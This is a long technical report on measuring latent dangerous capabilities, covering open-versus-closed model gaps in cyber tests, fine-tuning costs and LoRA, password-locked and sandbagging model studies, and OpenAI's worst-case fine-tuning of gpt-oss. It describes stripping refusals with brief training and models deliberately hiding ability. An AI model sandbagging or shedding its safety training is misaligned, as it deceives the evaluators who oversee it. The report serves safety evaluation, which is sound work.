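In October 2025, Epoch AI compared the best ECI scores of open and closed models over time. The open models trailed by an average of 3.5 months (90% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3) and by an average of 7 ECI points (interval 0 to 14). The gap had varied a lot, and it closed for a while in 2024, when Llama 3.1 405B was level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Epoch AI changed the method for its May 2026 edition. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and looked for the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To test significance, it resampled the benchmark scores many times and recalculated the index each time. It counted the two models as level if the open one beat the closed one in at least 5% of these samples. The average gap was four months and 8 points, with an interval of 7 to 11 points.

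The increase from three months to four doesn't show that open models fell further behind. The methods differ, and four months lies well inside the earlier interval.

The 5% rule is lenient. If the open model must have the higher score outright, the gap grows from four months to six. Models with few test results also beat the closed model in 5% of the samples more easily, because their resampled scores vary more. The six-month figure is more useful for choosing a proxy, since an evaluator will use the scores themselves in a transfer rule.

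A gap in points doesn't convert neatly into months. Epoch AI compares the 8-point gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart, yet it estimates the lag at four months. The generous rule explains part of this difference. Epoch AI also counts from the last day the older closed model was still level with the best, which can be months after its release. If a closed model comes out in August, a clearly better one replaces it in November, and an open model matches the first one in April, the lag is eight months between release dates but five by Epoch AI's method.

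Epoch AI thinks its estimate of the gap may be too low, for two reasons. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers optimise harder for the public ones. Companies also don't always release their best closed models, and the index doesn't include unreleased models.

The average gap can also be far from the gap on the day of a study. Epoch AI's average gap between the best open and closed models is 8 ECI points, but Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the gap at 5 points on 1 September 2026 and notes that it resets with every release cycle.

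### Cyber tests by AISI and CAISI

A general index is weak evidence about a particular danger. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for dangerous abilities for the government, has directly measured how far open-weight models are behind the frontier in hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports two kinds of test on GLM-5.2 and another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro.

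The first is a set of 70 narrow tasks in areas such as reverse engineering, web exploitation and cryptography. Eighteen suit a technical person without cyber experience, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner and 8 an expert with more than ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens (word fragments) per attempt. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months earlier, at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The closest matches were the same when AISI used its full set of 96 tasks and a limit of 50 million tokens, so the result doesn't seem to depend on the token limit.

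The second test is a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", with about 20 machines on four subnetworks. A complete attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. It got about as far as Opus 4.5, which is just under seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not among the best closed models at hacking.

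For open models released between January and September 2025, AISI's internal tests had found gaps of 6 to 10 months. So the gap in cyber ability has narrowed, at least up to the closed models of February 2026. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence than the results on narrow tasks because it has only a few such networks.

AISI gave the models equal numbers of tokens, but their tokens differ in price. At list prices, one run of 100 million tokens costs about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 70 runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. AISI didn't test whether those extra runs would close the gap. Evaluators who report a gap should say which resource they held equal.

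Later in July, the two governments' institutes jointly tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, shortly before the planned release of its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) uses the same simulated network and ExploitBench, a public benchmark of 41 vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A model gets a vulnerable version of V8 and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. The most severe outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the victim's machine.

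| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Tasks with arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the network, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The institutes' text gives most of these figures, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* adds the closed models' ExploitBench score and GLM-5.2's score of zero. Kimi K3 also completed the whole network attack in one of its ten runs, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven runs.

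UK AISI and CAISI call these results preliminary. Their access to Kimi K3 allowed only a few tests, and they based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone. They switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards, such as classifiers, so blocked answers shouldn't distort the comparison much. They don't express the gap in months.

### Long tasks, untested potential and sudden jumps

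GLM-5.2 was four months behind on narrow cyber tasks and nearly seven on the long network attack. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a similar pattern in other organisations' data on models up to October 2025. The gap was four months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a collection of mainstream benchmarks, and up to eight months on tasks from METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete. AISI suggests that developers who aren't in the lead may optimise more heavily for mainstream benchmarks, or that open models may be worse at long, autonomous tasks.

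However, Mozilla fitted trends to METR's data in 2026 and got a gap of about 4.4 months, hardly more than Epoch AI's general estimate. Mozilla campaigns for open AI, so its estimate deserves some caution, but its data are more recent. The evidence that gaps are wider on long tasks is therefore suggestive, and it comes from a few tests.

The gap more clearly varies with the kind of task. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* describes results on WeirdML, a set of 19 unusual machine-learning problems that require a model to understand the data it receives. In mid-2025, open models had still not caught up with OpenAI's o1 generation on WeirdML after 11 months, when Epoch AI's average gap was about three months. An evaluator therefore can't apply a published figure for the gap to a different test.

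The cause of a gap matters as well as its size. AISI can't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it couldn't keep a long plan going. Training on exploits would help with a lack of hacking skill but might do nothing for planning. If the target can already plan well, it might gain much more than the proxy from training on the same exploits.

None of these measurements compares the models after serious elicitation. AISI did no special elicitation and thinks its setup slightly underestimates the open models' maximum capability. It notes in its earlier report that it often lacks fine-tuning access to the models it tests. The published gaps are between *p*₀ and *t*₀, but a claim about latent capability depends on the gap between the most that each model can reach. No one has measured that gap, which might be wider or narrower.

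Two details suggest that the difference could be large. CAISI ran its mathematics tests with a prompt from Z.ai that asks for an explanation, an answer and a confidence score. CAISI reports that scores were 5–10% lower without this prompt, which is more than most of the differences between GLM-5.2 and the best closed models on those tests. Kimi K3 completed only one run, but that run shows it can sometimes do far more than its average of 17 steps suggests. RL fine-tuning may improve such a model a great deal because it has occasional successes to build on.

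Refusals may also distort the measured gap, because CAISI switched off the closed models' external safeguards but did not remove the refusals that developers had trained into all the models.

A gap measured in months can also hide a sudden jump in ability. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest advances in cyber ability that AISI has seen since it began testing. GLM-5.2 came out two months later and matched models from before the jump. AISI says its result doesn't predict whether open models will make the same jump. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) shows the same thing on the Artificial Analysis index. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 51, the same as GPT-5.4, which was only 3.4 months older, while the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

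If the target gained a new ability in the last four months, a proxy four months behind may not have it even in a weak form. Kimi K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 tasks, so the odds rule can't be used there. An evaluator can still study the proxy's gain on easier steps, such as crashing the program, but must then extrapolate from those steps to the missing ability, which requires evidence from a series of models.

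### Distillation and misleading matches

Two models with equal scores may still differ in underlying ability. One possible reason is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers often do this openly. DeepSeek, for example, trained a version of Alibaba's Qwen 32B on outputs from its reasoning model R1 and published it alongside R1.

In distillation, a stronger model answers a set of prompts, and the developer fine-tunes a weaker model on the answers. The weaker model can only learn from what the answers contain, so it improves most on the kinds of questions the developer asked. If those questions resemble public benchmarks, its benchmark scores may come close to the stronger model's. It may still do much worse on unfamiliar problems, where the stronger model can draw on knowledge and skills that didn't appear in the answers.

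This would cause trouble in a proxy study because the capability gap would look small on the benchmark, and the evaluator would expect the two models to respond alike to new training. A later section covers how distilled models actually respond to further training.

The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's results. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot AI of training Kimi K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced requests about attacking computers, so a dataset of Claude's answers would contain a lot of general knowledge and programming but little on exploits. A model trained on it could do well on standard benchmarks and badly on ExploitBench.

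The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. An accusation by a government official doesn't establish how Moonshot AI trained its model. The Decoder argues that the institutes' results support the explanation, because switching off the safeguards revealed abilities in the US models that are hard to reach through public interfaces. But those results don't show where Kimi K3's abilities came from.

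An ordinary lag could also explain these scores. In CAISI's tests earlier that month, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview scored 57.2%. Kimi K3's 32% is not very far below the score of GPT-5.5, which came out about three months earlier. The two sets of tests may not be fully comparable, since GLM-5.2 scored 21% in one and 24% in the other. Still, the gap between Kimi K3 and the leading models' 76% may mostly reflect how fast those models had improved. GLM-5.2 also doesn't fit the idea that Chinese models in general had cyber data blocked, because it was closer to the frontier on cyber tasks than overall.

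There is better evidence that public benchmarks can make open models look closer to closed models than they are, whatever the cause. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 and three closed models on public benchmarks and on PortBench, its own unpublished test, in which a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
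| OTIS AIME 2025 (mathematics, public) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (science, public) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software, public) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench (software, private) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |

GLM-5.2 trails GPT-5.5 by about 6 points on the public software test and 36 on the private one. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found that the model performed significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

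Training directly on benchmark-like problems, without using another model's outputs, would produce the same pattern as distillation. The tests also differ in ways other than secrecy. Every model scores close to 100% on the mathematics test, so it can't distinguish them, and rewriting a whole program probably takes longer than fixing a reported bug.

When choosing a proxy, knowing the cause matters less than checking whether the proxy still matches the target on new tasks. Artificial Analysis recently rebuilt its index so that developers can't train on most of it, PYMNTS reports. An evaluator can do something similar on a small scale by writing new tasks in the domain of interest, keeping them private, and running both models on them before paying for any training. If the proxy matches the target on the public benchmark but falls well behind on the new tasks, the second result is the better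 starting point for the estimate.

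## What an unrestricted training run consists of

How much the proxy gains depends on how well the evaluator trains it. One quick attempt will probably produce a small gain, and any of the transfer rules will then give too low an estimate for the target. The evaluator therefore has to decide how much effort is enough.

There is no standard procedure for an unrestricted training run. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that results vary with the training settings and the contents of the data, and that researchers measure effort in different units, such as tokens, training steps or compute. They knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such a run before release.

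### The imagined actor's budget

The run simulates what a particular person or group might do with the target, so the evaluator first decides who that is and how much money for computing, time, skill and training data they have. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, and they are unsure whether the difficulty of getting data would hold anyone back.

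In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) improved a hacking agent on a very small budget. Eight hours on one H100, a graphics chip (GPU) built for AI, cost them less than $36. They used no stronger model and no human solutions. The agent was built on an open-weight Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. With one attempt per task, it initially solved 58% of 36 test tasks from a competition for high-school students. They raised this to above 80%, a relative increase of more than 40%.

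Most of that gain came from methods that leave the weights unchanged. The most effective was letting the model rewrite its own instructions after each failure. The headline figure also counts repeated attempts, which an attacker can't make on a system that locks them out. Training the model on 33 of its own successful runs also improved its results on the test tasks, but takes more compute to set up. An actor with $36 would therefore probably spend it on prompts and extra attempts, and an evaluator who only trains the proxy would underestimate that actor.

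The transfer rules assume that the proxy and the target get the same training, meaning the same data and the same number of passes over it. If the target uses five times as many parameters for each token, that training costs about five times as much, so a budget that covers the proxy may not cover the target. The evaluator should check that the imagined actor could pay to train the target.

### Held-out data and refusals

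The evaluator next divides the problems into three parts: one for training, one for choosing between versions of the trained model, and one for testing. Close variants of the same problem belong in the same part. Otherwise the model can score well by remembering problems from training. This may be a weakness of the honeypot study by Sayed and colleagues.

Good problems are scarce in many dangerous fields, and splitting them three ways leaves few for the test. Wei and colleagues had 90 usable tasks and kept 36 for testing. A score of 58% on 36 tasks has a standard error of about 8 points, so the choice of tasks alone could move the score by about 16 points either way. Comparing scores on the same tasks before and after training helps, but a 5-point gain on a test this small is still very weak evidence of improvement.

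Before any training on the task itself, the evaluator removes the proxy's refusals with a short round of training that teaches it to answer requests it would have declined. This is usually easy. Casper and colleagues report that dozens of fine-tuning steps have consistently been enough to undo developers' safety training. The evaluator then runs the test again, as the correction for refusals requires.

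That extra measurement also shows whether the model has lost ability. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) trained several models to stop refusing. Refusals fell almost to zero, but scores on most other tasks also fell. Later training would first have to make up such a loss, so an evaluator who missed it would underestimate the proxy's gain.

### SFT, RL or both

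SFT needs good example answers, while RL needs a reliable grader and a model that sometimes succeeds. The best evidence on what each can recover comes from experiments in which researchers deliberately hide an ability in a model and then try to restore it by training. They know what the model can do, so they can see how much of the ability the training failed to recover.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues introduced the usual method in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). They trained open models of about 7 billion parameters to give strong answers when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model, usually Pythia-1B. Then they trained the locked models further without the password. They used 10% of the problems to train the weak model, 40% to install the lock, 30% to try to remove it and 20% for the final test. They treated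 the score with the password as the ceiling.

In coding and mathematics, training on a single good demonstration for many passes often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, required a few hundred demonstrations, probably because a one-letter answer contains much less information than a worked solution. Training on demonstrations from one subject usually recovered performance on the others too, even when each subject had its own password.

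The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the examples came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often stayed far below their full performance, however many examples they saw. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens evaluations like the one Anthropic ran on Claude 3, which relied on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. On a fourth task, explaining what is wrong with a piece of code, even correct demonstrations left the model far short of its full performance, apparently because it couldn't imitate their style well. Training on answers from the strong version of the same model closed the gap.

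RL avoids the problem of imitation, since the model learns from its own attempts. It recovered most of the hidden ability in coding and code criticism, but did badly in mathematics when the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, which almost never gets those problems right. A model that rarely succeeds gives RL little to reinforce. If the model makes 32 attempts at each problem and training rewards those that score above the average of the 32, the model learns nothing from a problem when every attempt fails. At least one attempt succeeds on about 28% of problems if each attempt has a 1% chance of success, but on only 3% if the chance is 0.1%.

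Doing SFT first and RL afterwards is a sensible default. Greenblatt and colleagues often reached high scores faster this way than with RL alone, even with mediocre demonstrations. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes recent work in which SFT on a weak model's annotated answers, followed by RL with the weak model as grader, recovered almost all of the hidden performance. However, most of today's proxies reason at length before they answer, and Taylor and colleagues warn that demonstrations from another model could disrupt the proxy's own reasoning style. In that case, RL alone may be better.

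Taylor and colleagues also tested these methods under more adversarial conditions. One team prepared five models, two of which hid some of their ability, and a second team had to find out which two. Both were versions of Llama 3.3 70B that imitated the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. One, called Cedar, underperformed on many tasks, and the other, Oak, only on hacking tasks that involved tools. A single correct demonstration of the task restored both models' full performance.

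Training on a different task from the one being tested raised scores less reliably. Cedar's score on the hacking tasks rose 17 points after it was trained on a demonstration from the GPQA science questions. Oak, trained on one of a set of reasoning tasks, gained 7 points on that set but none on hacking. The training data therefore have to include the kind of task being evaluated.

These results probably make elicitation look easier than it is. In a toy experiment with very small models, Greenblatt and colleagues needed two to four times as many demonstrations when the lock was present from the start of training. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* cites a finding that fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated data erases most behaviours that researchers implant this way. It also describes *The Elicitation Game* (2025), in which Hofstätter and colleagues tried to build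 a stronger lock by combining a password with a technique called circuit breaking. Fine-tuning still recovered the model's coding ability, although prompting could not.

Fine-tuning is now the standard against which newer elicitation methods are judged. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) tested a method that works on a model's internal signals and needs only about 40 pairs of honest and underperforming answers. The method did as well as fine-tuning in tests that included eleven password-locked models. An evaluator with a proxy's weights could use both methods.

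### Memory and cost

Full fine-tuning of a large proxy needs a lot of memory because training stores several numbers for every parameter. Adam, the usual optimiser (the rule that turns errors into changes in the weights), keeps two running averages for each parameter. Mixed-precision training does most of the calculation with 16-bit numbers, but also keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights so that very small changes aren't lost.

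| Stored for each parameter | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Weight, 16-bit | 2 |
| Gradient (the direction and size of the suggested change), 16-bit | 2 |
| Copy of the weight, 32-bit | 4 |
| Adam's average of recent gradients, 32-bit | 4 |
| Adam's average of their squares, 32-bit | 4 |
| Total | 16 |

A model with a trillion parameters, such as those in the Kimi K2 family, therefore needs about 16 terabytes of memory, or 200 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. Training also uses memory for activations, the intermediate results the model computes as it processes text, so the actual requirement is higher.

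LoRA needs gradients and running averages only for the small adapter it adds. The frozen weights of a trillion-parameter model take 2 bytes each, or 2 terabytes in total, which fills 25 GPUs. The adapter adds fairly little to that. For Llama 3.1 8B, a large adapter with 256 columns in each *B* has about 700 million parameters. At 16 bytes per parameter, it needs 11 gigabytes, while full fine-tuning needs 128 gigabytes.

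LoRA saves much less computation than memory. For each weight and each token, full fine-tuning does one multiplication to compute the output, one to pass the error back to earlier layers and one to compute the weight's gradient. LoRA skips the last one for the frozen weights, so it needs slightly more than two thirds of the computation of full fine-tuning, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025).

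Wei and colleagues' GPU price works out at no more than $4.50 an hour. At that rate, 200 GPUs cost up to $21,600 a day and 25 cost $2,700. How long the evaluator needs them depends mainly on the method. Take a trillion-parameter model that uses 32 billion parameters for each token, and assume that each GPU manages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second:

- SFT on 100 million tokens takes about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, or 13 GPU-hours. That is $60, and four minutes on 200 GPUs.
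- RL on 10,000 problems, with 32 attempts at each and 8,000 tokens per attempt, takes about 455 GPU-hours, or $2,000.
- The same RL run on long hacking tasks, with a hundred times as many tokens per attempt, costs about $200,000.

The comparison holds even though real runs are less efficient than this, especially while a model is writing out its attempts, and evaluators need many runs to find good settings. The hard part of SFT is getting 200 connected GPUs at all, and the calculation itself is cheap. For RL on long tasks, generating the attempts accounts for most of the cost.

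An outside group with 25 or 32 GPUs can therefore use LoRA on a trillion-parameter proxy but can't fully fine-tune it. The group could fully fine-tune a smaller proxy, but that would usually widen the capability gap. Or it could accept LoRA, one of the restrictions that made commercial fine-tuning services unsatisfactory, and measure how much performance it loses.

### When LoRA is enough

For some years the evidence suggested that LoRA was worse than full fine-tuning. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) compared the two on programming and mathematics, using either about 100,000 prompt-response pairs or about 20 billion tokens of ordinary text. LoRA learned less, but it also preserved more of the model's existing knowledge.

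Thinking Machines Lab trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with adapters of rank 1 to 512 (the rank is the number of columns in *B*) and searched for the best learning rate, or step size, for each. On two common SFT datasets, large adapters followed almost the same learning curve as full fine-tuning. Small adapters kept up at first but then fell behind, and those with lower ranks fell behind sooner.

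The explanation is the adapter's capacity to store information. Earlier research found that a network can store at most about 2 bits per parameter, and typical training text contains about 1 bit per token that the model couldn't already predict. In RL, the model learns only whether an attempt was better or worse than the others, which is about 1 bit per attempt regardless of its length. The table applies these figures to adapters for Llama 3.1 8B, assuming 500 tokens per SFT example.

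| Training | Information, at most | Rank 1 (about 6 million bits) | Rank 256 (about 1.4 billion bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL, 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each | 320,000 bits | Fits | Fits |
| SFT on 100,000 examples | 50 million bits | Too large | Fits |
| Further pretraining on 20 billion tokens | 20 billion bits | Too large | Too large |

This is a rough guide, because a model doesn't have to memorise its training data to learn a skill from them, but it agrees with the experiments. In RL on mathematics problems, even rank-1 LoRA matched full fine-tuning, including on harder competition problems that were not in the training data. When the data exceed the adapter's capacity, LoRA keeps learning but needs more training to make the same progress.

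Some common choices make LoRA look worse than it is. Many researchers have added it only to the attention layers, which carry information between words, and this works clearly worse than adding it to the layers that hold most of the parameters. LoRA's best learning rate is about ten times that of full fine-tuning, so a comparison that uses the same rate for both is unfair to one of them. Large batches (many examples per update) also hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, and a higher rank doesn't fix that.

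Later work mostly supports these findings. Hugging Face has published a guide to reproducing them, also called *LoRA Without Regret*. *LoRA Training Provably Converges to a Low-Rank Global Minimum* (Kim et al., 2025) offers a theoretical reason why LoRA usually works. Under its assumptions, training ends either at a small adapter that fits the training data as well as possible or at a conspicuously large one that doesn't. An evaluator could therefore check the adapter's size for signs of a failed run, although a good fit to the training data doesn't guarantee a good test score.

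These results don't settle whether LoRA is adequate for a trillion-parameter proxy. Thinking Machines Lab worked with much smaller models, judged SFT by prediction error on text rather than by success at tasks, and tested RL only on mathematics. An evaluator with limited hardware can at least train a smaller model from the proxy's family with both LoRA and full fine-tuning on the same data. If the results agree, LoRA is probably adequate for data of that kind and quantity. If full fine-tuning is clearly better, the gain measured with LoRA on the large proxy is an underestimate.

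### Choosing a version and measuring again

During training, the evaluator saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, and later picks one. The last is often not the best. In Wei and colleagues' study, ten passes over the 33 successful runs gave a higher single-attempt score on the development tasks than five passes did. But the model's solutions became more alike, so it did worse when it had several attempts. The best checkpoint therefore depends on how many attempts the imagined actor gets.

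The evaluator should choose the checkpoint using data set aside for that purpose. Taylor and colleagues instead took the checkpoint with the largest gain on the evaluation itself, which was reasonable for finding hidden ability but exaggerates the gain. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true score of 50%, and the test has 100 questions. If their errors are independent, the best of the ten will score about 58% on average. Checkpoints from one run make similar mistakes, so the real effect is smaller, but it always raises the score.

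The final test repeats the tools, prompts and other conditions of the first, including the number of attempts. Evaluators often report pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If a model makes *n* attempts at a task and *c* of them succeed, the estimate is

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. With 3 successes in 12 attempts, pass@1 is 25% and pass@4 is about 75%. Anyone who compared pass@1 before training with pass@4 afterwards would find a gain of 50 points in a model that hadn't changed.

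The evaluator should also look for good prompts both before and after training, and use the best ones in both tests. If the untrained model gets a bare question and then learns the expected format in training, a better prompt could have produced part of the gain without any training. The target would not gain that part again, because people can already prompt it well.

### Eliciting a skill and teaching one

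A higher score after training can mean that the model already had the skill or that it learned the skill during training. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) explains why the usual measurements don't separate the two. A model with a hidden ability and a model without it score the same before training, and training may raise accuracy in both.

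They propose to measure how much information the model takes in from the training data and can use on new examples. The quantity is called excess description length, or EDL:

EDL = Σ (loss on example *i* just before training on it − average loss of the final model on new examples)

The sum covers the first pass through the data. With base-2 logarithms, the loss on an example is the number of bits needed to encode the right answer using the model's current predictions.

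For example, two models might start by guessing on yes-or-no questions, with a loss of 1 bit per question, and end with a loss of 0.1 bits on new questions. The first reaches that level after five examples, so its EDL is 5 × 0.9, or 4.5 bits. The second improves evenly over 1,000 examples, so its excess loss averages 0.45 bits and its EDL is 450 bits. Scores from before and after training would not distinguish the first model, which needed only a hint, from the second, which had to learn something.

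An evaluator can calculate EDL from the ordinary records of a training run and a test on new examples. However, the result depends on the training method, and loss also drops quickly early in training when a model is only learning the answer format. A small EDL suggests elicitation but doesn't show that the elicited skill was impressive.

Other experiments confirm that elicitation can take very little information. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (Donoway et al., 2025) reports that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the performance gap. A hundred parameters hold a few hundred bytes, about two or three sentences of text. That is hardly enough to encode a new skill, so most of the skill must have been in the model already. *Bits That Count* (2026) likewise finds that a few bits in a single example can be enough to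 elicit much of a model's best performance.

Even a few examples can teach a model something new instead of revealing an ability it already had. Taylor and colleagues' tasks included tic-tac-toe against a program that always plays the same way. After one demonstration, most models scored nearly 100%, including models that had not been underperforming on purpose, because the demonstration had taught them a single game whose moves they could repeat.

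Oak is harder to classify. The password raised its score on the hacking tasks by 13 points, but training on a single demonstration raised it by about 35, so training must have done more than undo the lock. It may have taught the model something about using the tools, or brought out ability that the password had left hidden. Honest models also gained, and one improved by 10 points on GPQA after one demonstration. A model's score under a prompt, even one with the right password, is therefore not an upper limit on what it already knows. Greenblatt and colleagues define possessing an ability as showing it under some reasonable prompt, but evaluators need a definition of latent capability that also includes abilities only training can reveal.

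To measure the target's latent capability, an evaluator should estimate what training elicits, because a skill that training teaches reflects the dataset more than the model. Wei and colleagues ruled out outside help partly for this reason, since they could not have told whether the model or the help had created the risk. Training a model on its own successful attempts adds no new facts, but a long RL run can still add a lot of information. DeepSeek's R1-Zero made 5.3 million attempts, which at 1 bit each comes to 5.3 million bits.

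The evaluator can train the proxy on 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 examples and report the score at each point. A steep rise followed by a plateau suggests that training elicited an ability the proxy already had, while a slow climb that continues to the end suggests that training taught it a new one. The plateau is the better basis for estimating the target's latent capability.

For a thief with a large specialist dataset, the whole gain matters. But that thief could train the open model on the same data without stealing anything, so the theft adds only the difference between the two models after training.

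## OpenAI's fine-tuning of gpt-oss as a full-scale example

In 2025, before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then compared it with closed models and other open ones (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). Until then, developers of open models had mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests, which reveals little about what someone could do with the weights.

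Wallace and colleagues wanted to know whether releasing gpt-oss would be dangerous, and did not estimate what a closed model would gain from the same training. Their study is still the closest published example of a full-scale proxy experiment, because OpenAI, a leading laboratory, used its own RL methods on an open model and gave closed models the same tests.

### The assumed attacker and the models compared

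Wallace and colleagues imagine an attacker who understands machine learning, has good RL software, can collect training data in the dangerous field and has a seven-figure dollar budget for GPU time. They assume this attacker can't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

The budget alone doesn't guarantee that. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips. At $4.50 an hour, the most Wei and colleagues can have paid, this comes to about $9.5 million, also a seven-figure sum. The attacker presumably lacks OpenAI's data and staff, and the money for the experiments that came before the final run.

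A serious outside evaluator could get the hardware to train the model further. It has 117 billion parameters, so full fine-tuning needs at least 24 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. OpenAI's RL software and training data are harder to match.

Wallace and colleagues started from a nearly finished version of gpt-oss and continued its RL training with the software OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. They expected targeted improvements and no dramatic change, because gpt-oss had already gone through a lot of RL. To avoid helping real attackers, they published only a general description of the method and kept the trained weights private.

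OpenAI's main closed model for comparison was o3, its own reasoning model. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High" capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, a newer product, as High in biology. The open models for comparison were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

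### Biology: most of the gain came from refusals and browsing

Wallace and colleagues first added a stage of RL that rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. This brought its refusal rate close to zero without lowering its scores on general benchmarks such as GPQA. They tested this version separately throughout the study, so an evaluator can measure how much of the total gain came from removing refusals.

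Next, OpenAI trained the model to search the web while it reasoned, because browsing had greatly improved earlier OpenAI models on biology tests. The training data included public biology questions, internal datasets and a synthetic set aimed at the model's weakest skill, finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. For the synthetic set, o3 inserted errors into protocols from the internet, and gpt-oss learned to find the errors.

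OpenAI used four of its own tests. The table combines the results from the paper and the model card.

| Test | Task | Expert score | Tuned gpt-oss against experts | Tuned gpt-oss against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on things people learn from colleagues or at the bench | 80% for the experts' most common answer, 63% for an expert at the 80th percentile | Between the two | One point higher |
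| ProtocolQA | Fix an error in a published protocol | 54% by consensus, 42% for the median expert | Lower | Lower |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Higher | Lower |
| TroubleshootingBench | Fix an error in an unpublished protocol that a scientist has used | 36.4% for an expert at the 80th percentile | Lower | Lower |

The one-point lead on Tacit Knowledge is too small to mean anything. When OpenAI tested the final release version for the model card, o3 scored higher. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) puts gpt-oss 1.2 points behind OpenAI's closed model.

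SecureBio, a non-profit that studies risks from biotechnology, provided four more tests. They cover work with particular pathogens, common methods in molecular biology, troubleshooting in virology, and knowledge that few experts have. On average, the tuned gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. However, the model card reports that SecureBio found gpt-oss to be less reliable than o3 and to give shallower answers. SecureBio's full assessment also included design tasks and manual probing by experts, which may explain why its finding was less favourable than the test scores.

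On Gryphon Free Response, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused every question, while the tuned version outscored the experts. Much of that gain comes from the model no longer refusing, so it overstates the increase in biological ability. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement across the biology tests to anti-refusal training and browsing. Even training on synthetic data about protocol errors did not bring the model up to the experts' level on ProtocolQA.

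Running the model several times on each question and taking the most common answer didn't help either.

### Hacking: almost no gain

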